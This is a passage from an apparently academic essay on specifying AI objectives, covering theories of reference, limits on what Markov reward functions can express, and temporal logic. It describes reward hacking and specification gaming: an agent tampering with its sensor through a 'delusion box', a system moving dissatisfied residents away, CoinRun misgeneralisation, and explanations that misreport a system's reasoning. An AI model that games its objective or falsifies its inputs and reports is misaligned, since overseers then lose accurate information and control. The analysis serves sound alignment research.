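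For most objectives it makes no difference whether Ryle or Kaplan is right. If a clinic's objective is "the first child born in the town in 2030 is healthy", the same child's health determines whether it is met on either view. Stipulating a name for that child in advance also doesn't protect against a system that influences which child is born first, because the name refers to whichever child that turns out to be.

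The difference appears when an objective compares an outcome with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the clinic wants the first child of 2030 to weigh more at birth than without its new programme. Without the programme, Ann would have been born first, at 3.0 kg, and Ben second, at 3.6 kg. With it, Ben is born first, at 3.5 kg. If "the first child of 2030" is read as a description, the programme meets the objective, because Ben weighs more than Ann would have. If the phrase is read as a name for Ben, the programme fails, because he weighs 100 grams less than he would have without it.

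### Which residents, and when

A similar problem can arise with people who already exist. Suppose a council gives a system the objective "the town's residents are satisfied in 2030". The town now has 1,000 residents, of whom 300 are dissatisfied. The system finds homes in another county for those 300, who move there and remain just as dissatisfied. In 2030 the town has 700 residents, all of them satisfied, so the objective is met.

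Write $R(x,t)$ for "$x$ lives in the town in year $t$" and $S(x,t)$ for "$x$ is satisfied in year $t$". The sentence can mean either of these:

$$\text{whoever lives there then:}\quad \forall x\,\big(R(x,2030)\to S(x,2030)\big)$$

$$\text{those who live there now:}\quad \forall x\,\big(R(x,\text{now})\to S(x,2030)\big)$$

The system has succeeded completely on the "then" reading, with 700 out of 700, but has failed on the "now" reading, with 700 out of 1,000. Both readings use the same meaning of "satisfied" and the same facts about 2030. Their formulas differ only in the date at which "lives in the town" applies. Logicians treat this as a question of scope, that is, whether "in 2030" governs "residents" as well as "satisfied".

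| What happens by 2030 | Whoever lives there then | Those who live there now |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 stay and the 300 become satisfied | met | met |
| The 300 move away, still dissatisfied | met | not met |
| All 1,000 move away and the 300 stay dissatisfied | met | not met |
| The 300 become satisfied, but 200 dissatisfied newcomers arrive | not met | met |

The third row follows from ordinary logic, though it looks odd. A statement about every resident of an empty town is true because there are no residents to make it false.

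Requiring both formulas rules out the last three rows. It still allows the system to move all 1,000 people somewhere they like better and leave the town empty. It also makes the objective impossible to meet if a single resident dies in 2029. The phrase "in 2030" could also mean either on some day of the year or on every day of it. Under the first reading, one good survey in March is enough.

The council can remove all these ambiguities once somebody notices them. If the councillors had their present neighbours in mind, they already meant something definite, and an engineer could have learned it by asking. But if it never occurred to them that anyone might move, his question would prompt a decision, as a question about toddlers would for the lake's manager. The "now" reading also has a practical advantage, because the council can replace the description with a list of 1,000 names. Ryle's view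 explains why it can't do that for the residents of 2030, some of whom aren't born yet.

### Wanting a fish

A true and unambiguous report of what someone wants can still make a bad objective. In "Specifying Desires" (2013), Delia Graff Fara considers Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. That report is true, but the words "to catch a fish" also cover catching a poisoned minnow, which would not satisfy Fiona because she wants a fish that is edible and big enough for a meal.

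Fara argued against theories that require a true report of an attitude to give its exact content. David Braun has defended the simpler principles against her. The minnow would not satisfy Fiona, whichever of them is right.

A friend who hears that Fiona wants to catch a fish understands that a minnow won't satisfy her. If a machine is given the same words as its objective, catching a minnow counts as a success. Similarly, the lake with the dead fish meets the manager's stated objective but isn't what the manager wanted. Fiona's desire may still be completely definite, and "a fish" certainly includes minnows. She has just used too few words to exclude everything she doesn't want.

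She could add words such as "edible" and "big enough for dinner". How much they help depends on whether it is settled how they apply to cases nobody has encountered.

### Whether past use settles new cases

People learn words from a finite number of examples, and Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) showed how little those examples determine by themselves. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time $t$ and is green, or if it is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds not examined before $t$ are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

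Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed just because its definition includes a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the colours, would need a date to define "green". His own solution was to favour "green" because people have used it in a great many successful predictions and have used "grue" in none.

Goodman's puzzle is about evidence. Given that "green" and "grue" each have a definite meaning, the puzzle is which one to use for predicting. So a machine that learns "green" from labelled pictures may lack the evidence to determine which word its teacher has in mind, even though the teacher means green.

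Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked what makes it true that the teacher means green. His example is addition, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, retell. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

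$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If so, she should have said 5. All her past sums fit both functions. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't establish that she should answer 125, because people also have dispositions to make mistakes. And some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition about how to add them.

Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no fact about what she means, so even an observer who knew everything about her mind and her history would not find one. If his argument works, meaning really is indeterminate, but equally so for every word anyone has ever used. It therefore gives the council no more reason to worry about "residents" than about "town" or "2030". The argument is a problem for theories of meaning, but it is little help in deciding which objectives need more work.

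Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They report that models trained on additions up to a certain length are nearly perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapses beyond it. Six published remedies extend the range, some by a lot, but none prevents the eventual collapse. Barman and colleagues conclude that a good score on a benchmark, which is one more finite set of cases, doesn't show that a model has acquired a rule. That seems right, but it doesn't cast doubt on what "plus" means, because they can mark the long sums wrong only by taking for granted that the sign means addition. They also cite work in which success on longer numbers depended heavily on how the digits were formatted, which looks more like an engineering fault than a semantic one. They propose asking models to write down the general function behind a word problem and then apply it to new numbers.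 That is a sensible test of a skill, but it also uses a finite number of cases.

Friedrich Waismann's "Verifiability" (1945) makes a more modest claim that matters more for objectives. Suppose a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought that past use of the word "gold" doesn't decide whether the substance is gold, because nobody had provided for such a case. He called this "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. A council can remove the vagueness of "tall building" by specifying "over 30 metres", but it can't write rules for cases nobody has imagined.

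The system might, for example, seed the lake with an engineered bacterium that kills everything harmful, settles permanently on swimmers' skin, and does nothing else as far as anybody can tell. Competent English speakers who knew all the facts could disagree about whether that lake is safe to swim in without any of them misusing the word. So "safe" is indeterminate for this lake, though a lake full of sewage is still definitely unsafe.

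In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), Mark Wilson adds that the answer people give can depend on accidents of history. He imagines islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird. If they first find one wrecked in the jungle, they decide it is a kind of house, not a bird. Either way, they think they are using their words as they always have. Asking them beforehand whether "bird" covers aeroplanes would not help, because their answer would depend on how the questioner described the plane.

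### What might settle new cases

The best-known reply to such arguments is that what words refer to depends partly on the world. Hilary Putnam and Kripke argued for this in the 1970s, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) summarizes it. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, "water" already referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the substances people had been dealing with. Speakers don't need to know what determines the reference of their words. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches because they rely on people who can.

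This helps with some objectives. The manager can't point at July's water, but she can take a sample in January, and whatever is the same kind of stuff in July falls under the same word. An objective that the lake contain no microcystin, a toxin that some algae produce, refers to something definite even if she couldn't recognise the molecule. Whether a radiating metal is gold depends on its atoms, and chemists could find out. So for words like these, some apparent cases of open texture are only cases of ignorance. But "safe" and "satisfied" don't stand for a substance with a hidden structure, so laboratory tests can't settle whether the bacterium on the swimmers' skin counts as making the lake unsafe.

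Even for "water", samples don't fully determine what the word refers to. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, notes that the history of the word can explain why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, which was never around. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to *oxygen*, because every sample anyone called "water" also contained oxygen. He tries several repairs, such as appealing to chemists, who call only pure samples "water" when they speak strictly. But chemists' strict use also varies with their purpose. A chemist who needs more warm water for a bath that keeps a reaction at the right temperature doesn't care about isotopes, while one measuring the effects of isotopes does. Since nobody believes that "water" is indeterminate between H₂O and oxygen, something besides the samples, such as what speakers intend, must help fix the reference.

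Putnam also argued that if words refer to whatever makes the sentences people accept come out true, then almost any assignment of things to words will do, provided the world contains enough things, because one can shuffle the things and adjust the properties to match. David Lewis replied that some referents are intrinsically easier to refer to than others. On his view, when several assignments fit equally well, the right one gives words the more *natural* referents, and the properties of fundamental physics are the most natural. This idea, called reference magnetism, would favour plus over quus and green over grue.

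Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, accepts that naturalness matters but doubts that it works independently of speakers. "Gold" refers to the element and not to "the element or fool's gold", and the element is certainly more natural. But speakers made that judgement themselves once they knew the facts. If naturalness could overrule speakers, "Europe" might refer to a tidy rectangle and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders, which Chalmers finds clearly unattractive. If it can't, then it matters mostly because speakers treat some words as standing for natural things. They do this more for "mass" than for "weight", and hardly at all for "Canberra". He allows that naturalness may still break ties.

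Most objectives that people care about use words more like "Canberra" than "mass", so reference magnetism won't help them much. Chalmers's own test is more useful. He asks what speakers would judge about a case if they knew all the relevant facts and thought it over. Before deployment, the council can apply this test to any case it can describe. If informed and reflective people still disagree, as they might about the bacterium, the word's meaning probably doesn't settle the case, and the council should decide what it wants.

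Kripke's reply to his own sceptic was that an answer to a sum is correct if it survives the community's checking and correction, with no need for an inner fact. Barman and colleagues observe that this helps speakers more than it helps models, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is compared with a fixed record of judgements about fixed cases. A written objective is in the same position once the people who wrote it are no longer involved. People who use the word "resident" every day correct one another when somebody stretches its meaning, but they can't correct a system that nobody is watching.

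Henry Jackman argues in "We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards" (1999) that what people say later helps to settle what their words mean now. If the islanders come to call aeroplanes birds, and the usage sticks, then "bird" covered aeroplanes all along. This would remove a good deal of indeterminacy, but it would make an objective harder to check in advance, because its reference would depend on events that haven't happened yet. It also fits poorly with Wilson's story. The islanders would not have called the plane a bird if it had crashed before they saw it fly, so they seem more to have decided what to call it than to have found out what they had meant. On this view, a system that can influence what people later say could also influence what its own objective had meant, which is part of the wider problem of objectives whose targets a system can affect.

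### Whether a language model's words refer

The manager types the objective, but a language model may restate it, break it into steps and write instructions for other programs. It then matters whether the model's words refer to anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen think language models' words may refer to things in the world. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might be produced. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke sends it as a text message after reading the claim in an article, his only source of information about Peano. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel, who proved the theorem. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back to Peano. The words in a model's training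 text have the same kind of history, so the fact that a model has never met Peano or seen a lake doesn't rule out its words referring to them. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, which they think depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community in the right way.

Ostertag replies that this makes reference too easy. In Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Ostertag sees no barrier in principle to models' words referring if models can have such intentions or if the intention is unnecessary, but he doubts both. His example of water and oxygen is meant to show that a word's history alone isn't enough for it to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) raise a further difficulty in a footnote in the preprint of their paper. A model learns from many speech communities at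 once, which might make the reference of its words quite indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

This dispute matters less for setting an objective than it seems. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke is wrong about him, and a model's words could also refer to the right things while the model was wrong about everything that mattered. If a system is told to spare the beeches, its word "beeches" might refer to beeches, but the system might still cut them all down because it mistakes them for elms.

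A similar question arises about the numbers a system produces. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an invented program, SmartCredit, that gives a bank customer called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage because of it. The bank tells her that 550 measures her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that. The program is a neural network, and the same network trained on other data might have predicted people's favourite films instead. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in facts outside the network, such as its history, and argue that existing theories of this kind need changing because they are too closely tailored to humans.

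Ostertag's objection has some force here. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, so its history includes both creditworthy people and people whom an assessor rated as creditworthy. That history alone doesn't determine whether a score of 550 refers to creditworthiness or to an assessor's rating of it. As long as the assessors are good, hardly anyone will notice the difference. But it would matter a great deal if the bank told another system to raise customers' scores, because a customer can impress an assessor without being able to repay a loan.

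### Goals that fit the examples and go wrong later

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply Wittgenstein's remarks about rules to machine goals. They argue that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of readings, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, and a rule for interpreting it would need interpreting too. A capable machine may therefore find a valid reading that its makers hate. Badea and Artus add that this danger grows the more the machine can affect the world, so it arises with a program that runs a hospital but not with a chess program.

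Badea and Artus's warning is sensible, but their examples don't all support their explanation. One is the "flying wedge" of early American football, in which a team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. The rules clearly allowed this without any strange interpretation. People discovered that they wanted different rules, and the authorities banned the wedge because it was dangerous and dull. Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that steals paperclips to enlarge its collection is similar, since stolen paperclips are paperclips on any reading. In both cases, as with Fiona's minnow, the words have a definite meaning that is too broad. "Do not harm people" is a better example for Badea and Artus, because new technology can affect people in ways that nobody has yet classed as harmful or harmless.

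In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of each level and ignore the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had led to the same behaviour, so the agent's experience fitted both goals, much as the emeralds fitted both green and grue. But the reward was for the coin, and the designers knew that they meant the coin, so the result is not a sign that goals are inherently ambiguous, as some readers thought. The designers could also change the training levels to separate the two goals, whereas nobody before $t$ can use emeralds from after $t$ to separate green from grue. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

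Later researchers have tried to break such ties without knowing in advance where they are. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, trains several classifiers to give the same answers on the labelled examples but differ as much as possible on new, unlabelled ones. A person then labels a few of the examples on which they differ, to choose between the classifiers. Stuart Armstrong calls the general task *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept from the settings in which somebody defined it to settings where its usual signs no longer occur together. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported an agent that handled the CoinRun test without any reward information from the new levels.

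In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training agents to minimise their worst *regret* instead of maximising their average score. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. A rare level in which the coin isn't at the end barely affects the average but can produce a large regret, so this kind of training gives such levels more weight. They prove that the misgeneralisation can't occur if training succeeds in minimising the worst regret. In their grid worlds, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training but did not always find a policy that minimised it. The method also needs a training process that can generate levels where the coin is elsewhere, and a reward function that scores them correctly.

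All these methods assume that somebody could say which extension of the concept is correct. For the coin, somebody could. For "bird" on Wilson's island, or for "safe" and the bacterium, a system that found both extensions and asked a person to choose would get an answer, but the person would be making the choice up on the spot. It may still be a good idea to ask. The system should just not treat the reply as a report of something the person had meant from the beginning. (A learning system's own categories may change too, which is a separate problem about world models.)

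Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that powerful systems will make such cases common, because they change the world in which people wrote their objectives. One of his examples is "transparency", which at training time means explaining one's reasoning clearly. Later, the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect what it computed. Spizzirri says the concept has then split in two, and the original objective doesn't distinguish between them. "Consent" splits in the same way when users approve actions that they would have refused before the system won their trust. He thinks collecting fresh data wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because people would express their new preferences in the old vocabulary.

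The general point is strong because it turns Waismann's rare oddities into a normal result of deployment, but the examples are weaker. People who asked for an explanation of a system's reasoning presumably wanted a true one even before they had met a convincing false one, so the problem seems to be that explanations are hard to check, not that the word has two meanings. Doctors and lawyers worried about manipulated consent long before there were AI assistants. In both cases, if someone had described the case to the people who wrote the objective, they might well have said at the start which meaning they wanted. His argument is strongest in cases where they could not have answered.

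Spizzirri thinks specifications become a problem when they stop changing in response to the process they govern, which he calls closure. He thinks regular retraining only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a newer one. He wants a system whose values, and the concepts it uses to express them, keep developing through interaction, but he admits that nobody knows whether this is possible. He also grants that he hasn't shown that every closed approach is hopeless.

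An objective that always stays open to revision can end up being revised to match whatever the system did, as when the council raised its bacteria limit after the water exceeded it. For a revision to be an improvement, somebody has to be able to tell that the new wording is closer to what people wanted. When "safe" has to cover a kind of lake that didn't exist in January, the people who wrote the standard can judge this only after somebody describes the new lake to them, and they will judge wrongly if the description leaves out the bacterium on the swimmers' skin.

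## Which outcomes a reward function can name

However the manager decides to use the word "safe", she has to express her decision as numbers before a reinforcement learning system can use it. Some objectives can't be expressed that way, even when everyone agrees on what the words mean.

### What a reward of 7 means

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between a language's syntax, which is its expressions and the rules for combining them, and its semantics, which is what the expressions mean. In reinforcement learning, the expressions are rewards. The usual rule for combining them is to add them up over time, often giving later ones less weight (discounting), and to average over chance. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning only from how the whole reward function ranks policies, or ways of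 behaving.

The engineer's reward at the lake is 1 for each hour with a reading below 200 and 0 for any other hour. Suppose a colleague uses 7 and −3 instead. A day with $k$ good hours scores $k$ on the first scheme and $7k-3(24-k)=10k-72$ on the second. Both schemes rank all possible days in the same order, so they mean the same thing, and a 7 in one means what a 1 means in the other. This holds only because every day has 24 readings. If the system could switch the sensor off, the colleague's scheme would give it a reason to skip the bad hours, and the engineer's would not.

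A small addition to a reward function can also change its meaning. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. She collects the most of this bonus by repeatedly getting slower and then faster again. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that such a bonus is harmless only if it is a difference between the values of two successive states, so that backsliding subtracts as much as improvement adds and a loop back to the starting point adds nothing.

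### Treat exactly one

A reward function is *Markov* if it depends only on what is happening now (the current state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on anything earlier. Most reinforcement learning uses such rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which objectives they can express. One of their ways to define an objective is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the set if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. They proved that for some environments and some sets, no Markov reward function does this. (Abel and Ho's informal version has such a set in *every* finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, paying 1 for the acceptable actions always works.)

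Suppose the lake has a north bay and a south bay. The manager wants to try a new treatment on either bay and keep the other for comparison. The system visits the north bay and then the south bay, and at each it either treats the water (T) or leaves it alone (L). The objective is "treat exactly one", so only TL and LT are acceptable.

A Markov reward at the south bay can depend on what the system does there, but not on what it did in the north. The value of a policy is therefore a sum $f+g$, where $f$ depends only on the action in the north and $g$ only on the action in the south. So

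$$V(TL)+V(LT)=f(T)+g(L)+f(L)+g(T)=V(TT)+V(LL).$$

If both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side must be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of numbers works.

An engineer might ignore this problem and give a reward of 1 for treating the north bay and 1 for leaving the south bay alone. The system will then choose to treat the north bay and leave the south (TL), which is acceptable. But if ice blocks the north bay, the same rewards lead the system to leave both bays untreated, although the manager would have been happy for it to treat the south bay instead. The rewards produce a good policy while the north bay is open, but they don't express the manager's objective, and nobody would notice this until the bay was blocked.

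What a reward function can express also depends on how strictly we define "express". For example, the rule "don't treat both" allows TL, LT and LL. A reward of −1 for each treatment ranks all three above TT, but a system that maximises it will always treat neither. Abel and colleagues' stricter criterion requires all the acceptable policies to tie for best. No Markov reward can meet it here, because the equation above forces TT into the tie as well.

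*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for the strict version. A set of policies is the set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to some list of permitted actions for each state. Given such a list, a suitable reward is 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. "Treat exactly one" has no such list, because both actions would have to be permitted at both bays, and the list would then permit treating both. "Always go in the same direction" and "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" fail for the same reason.

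An engineer can check in advance whether any reward function expresses a given objective. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and an objective, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random objectives in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some objectives could not be expressed. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. An objective can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function working in both, so an engineer who doesn't know which environment the system will face may be unable to write a suitable reward function in advance.

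### Adding memory

The engineer can solve the two-bay problem by making the state at the south bay record whether the system treated the north bay. The engineer can then give a reward of 1 in the south for doing the opposite of what the system did in the north, so TL and LT score 1, and TT and LL score 0. The proof no longer applies because $g$ now depends on both actions. If ice blocks the north bay, the system treats the south bay. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, describe a general way to build such states.

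With 20 bays, a full record of which ones the system has treated can take $2^{20}$ different values, just over a million. For "treat exactly one", though, the system only has to remember whether it has treated none, one or more than one. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on planning, gives an algorithm that automatically converts a process with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards, but somebody still has to specify which features of the history matter.

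### The exact conditions

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from a person's preferences between *histories*, which are records of everything the system observed and did, and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the person prefers the gamble it produces. A Markov reward can then express the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

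- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on $t$.

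John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone who meets the first four conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility $u$. The fifth condition is new, and it lets people calculate the utility of a history one step at a time:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front. "Treat exactly one" breaks this condition. After treating the north bay, leaving the south bay alone is better than treating it, and after leaving the north bay alone, it is worse. A factor that is never negative can shrink a difference or remove it, but it can't reverse it.

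The first four conditions determine whether a reward exists, but that reward depends on the whole history unless the fifth also holds. Bowling and colleagues define this history-dependent reward as the change in utility that each step brings, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$.

Ordinary objectives can violate the first four. Suppose the manager wants as many open days at the beach as possible, as long as the expected number of dead fish is at most 100. Plan A gives 30 open days and 150 dead fish, and plan B gives 20 open days and no dead fish. She chooses B because A breaks her limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the town will replace whichever plan she chooses with one that gives 25 open days and no dead fish. Plan A then gives an average of 27.5 open days and 75 dead fish, which is within her limit, so she switches to A and violates independence. She may also violate completeness if she has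 never considered how many fish an open day is worth.

Using several rewards at once avoids some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is a multidimensional reward that characterises it. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressive power always comes from violating at least one of their conditions. People can reasonably disagree about whether that counts against using several rewards or against the conditions.

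### A reading of the sensor or a state of the lake

The histories in these theorems are records of observations and actions, so the theorems cover preferences between records, while the manager's preference is between lakes. If a clean lake and a filthy lake with a faulty sensor would produce the same record, the theorems don't cover her preference for the clean one. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the system does, such as an inspector who takes her own samples. The extra samples help, but they are still observations of the lake.

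Even an agent that predicts extremely well can have this problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It is close to an ideal predictor, though no computer could run it. But its reward arrives as part of each observation, so it maximises a number in its own input.

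In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving such an agent a *delusion box*, a device that can replace any observation with any other before it reaches the agent. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1. With the box, the agent can get 1 at every step, and without it the agent averages some $r<1$. If the agent gives probability $P$ to the box's existence, using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $rP+(1-P)$. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

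$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.8 without the box will use the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. Hibbard says that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but the arguments don't depend on how the agent makes its predictions, so a better world model wouldn't stop it from using the box.

At the lake, the delusion box could be a line of code that overwrites the sensor's reading with 3. A controller with AIXI's abilities might correctly infer that the lake was full of sewage and still score 24 out of 24. The score would also be correct, because $R$ counts low readings and all 24 were low.

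This also shows a limit of Abel and Ho's account. As long as no policy can interfere with an accurate sensor, a reward for clean water and a reward for low readings rank all policies the same way, so on their account the two rewards mean the same thing. The rankings differ only where a policy can tamper with the sensor. Engineers who test the controller where it can't reach the sensor therefore can't tell which reward they have given it.

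### Hibbard's construction

Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent first learns from its history $h$ which program best explains what it has seen:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|},$$

where $|q|$ is the length of the program. This model has internal states $z$ that the agent never observes directly, such as the amount of bacteria in the water. The designer defines a utility on those states, and the agent averages over what they might be:

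$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

If $u_{q_0}$ is 1 when the water in the model is safe and 0 otherwise, then $u(h)$ is the probability that the water is safe, given everything the system has seen and done. Suppose this probability is 0.4, and the system then overwrites the sensor and sees a 3. It would have seen a 3 whether or not the water was safe, so the probability is still 0.4. The system gains nothing by tampering, and its dosing gets worse because it no longer gets readings from the lake.

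In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent scores a point whenever it predicts the next value correctly. While it observes the variable, it is right three times out of four and guesses the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the delusion box on, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. The two examples are not a general proof, and in neither can the agent change the variable it is predicting, whereas the lake controller's job is to change the water. Hibbard also notes that in a fully predictable world the agent would eventually have no reason to keep observing.

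One large assumption of the construction is that the designer can describe the right variable before the model exists. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". He takes for granted an algorithm that finds the parts of the learned model matching "John Smith" and "healthy". If nothing in the model matches, or several things do, the utility function is undefined. The match can also change as the agent's model changes.

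The other assumption is that the model represents the water and the sensor reading separately. Hibbard's agent learns to do this because it sometimes switches the box on during training. When it switches the box off again, the observations continue as if it had never interfered, so something other than the observation must have kept the value. A lake controller whose sensor has always been clean and accurate has no such evidence. The shortest program that explains its data may use one variable for both the water and the reading. "Bacteria in the water" would then match that variable, and the system would treat overwriting the sensor as cleaning the lake.

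Hibbard's utility is still a function of the history, but that history includes the agent's *actions*, so it doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau. A reading of 3 could come from a clean lake or a hacked sensor, but if the history shows that the agent overwrote the sensor first, the reading is not evidence of a clean lake. In principle, an engineer could do without the world model and define a reward on histories that ignores every reading after tampering. But he would have to list every kind of tampering in advance, whereas an agent with a good world model would infer which actions make the readings unreliable.

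### Always, eventually and by 1 July

Temporal logic is a notation for objectives about whole histories. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Let $s$ mean "the lake is safe to swim in today". Each step is one day, and 1 January is step 0, so 1 July is step 181 in a non-leap year.

| Formula | In words | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
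|---|---|---|---|
| $\Box s$ | always safe | yes | no |
| $\Diamond s$ | eventually safe, on at least one day | no | yes |
| $\Box\Diamond s$ | however long you wait, another safe day will come | no | no |
| $\Diamond_{\le 181}\, s$ | safe on some day up to 1 July | yes | yes |
| $\bigcirc^{181} s$ | safe on 1 July | yes | yes |

Writing a goal in this notation makes people notice choices that are easy to miss in English. "Safe by 1 July" could mean the fourth formula, which would be satisfied by a lake that was safe on 3 March and unsafe from then on. The manager's own sentence corresponds to the last formula.

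Computer scientists call a requirement a *safety property* if every violation can be identified from a finite record and nothing that happens later can undo it. "Always safe" is one, because a single unsafe day violates it. The term also covers requirements unrelated to harm, such as "the sluice never opens twice in a day". A *liveness property*, such as "eventually safe", can still be satisfied after any finite record. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in *Defining Liveness* (1985) that every requirement of this kind combines a safety property with a liveness property. An inspector who finds a lake unsafe every summer for fifty years still cannot conclude that the objective "eventually safe" has failed, because the lake could become safe later. If the objective included a deadline, she could conclude that it had failed once the deadline passed.

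The difference matters for learning as well as for inspection. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin (2022) proved that a system can guarantee it will probably find a nearly optimal policy, after a limited number of trials in an unknown environment, only for objectives that a fixed, finite number of steps will decide. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Rajeev Alur and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm gives this guarantee for safety properties in general, even though a finite record can show that one has been violated.

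Suppose the objective is "sewage never gets in", and the sluice has two settings. One never leaks, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking each day. Over an unlimited future, the leaky setting is certain to fail, so the choice of setting determines whether the objective is met. But the chance of seeing a leak in 1,000 days of trials is only about 0.1%. More trials would help with this sluice, but however many are run, a sufficiently rare leak would probably not show up. If the objective only runs to 1 July, the leaky setting has about a 0.02% chance of failing, so mistaking it for the other hardly matters.

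Later researchers have avoided these results by assuming more or requiring less. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi, 2023) gives a guarantee in which the number of trials depends on how quickly a good policy satisfies the objective. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur and colleagues, 2023) makes distant failures count for less, which removes the sensitivity to tiny probabilities but also weakens any requirement that something never happen. Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues (2024) showed how to translate any objective of this kind into an average reward with finite memory. A system can then learn the best policy in the limit, but there is no bound on how long that will take.

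Temporal logic can specify exactly when a condition $s$ must hold, but $s$ itself has to be defined separately. If $s$ is the daily label "safe", and that label comes from the sensor under the bathing platform, then $\Box s$ refers to an unbroken run of low readings.

### Which runs count as completed tasks

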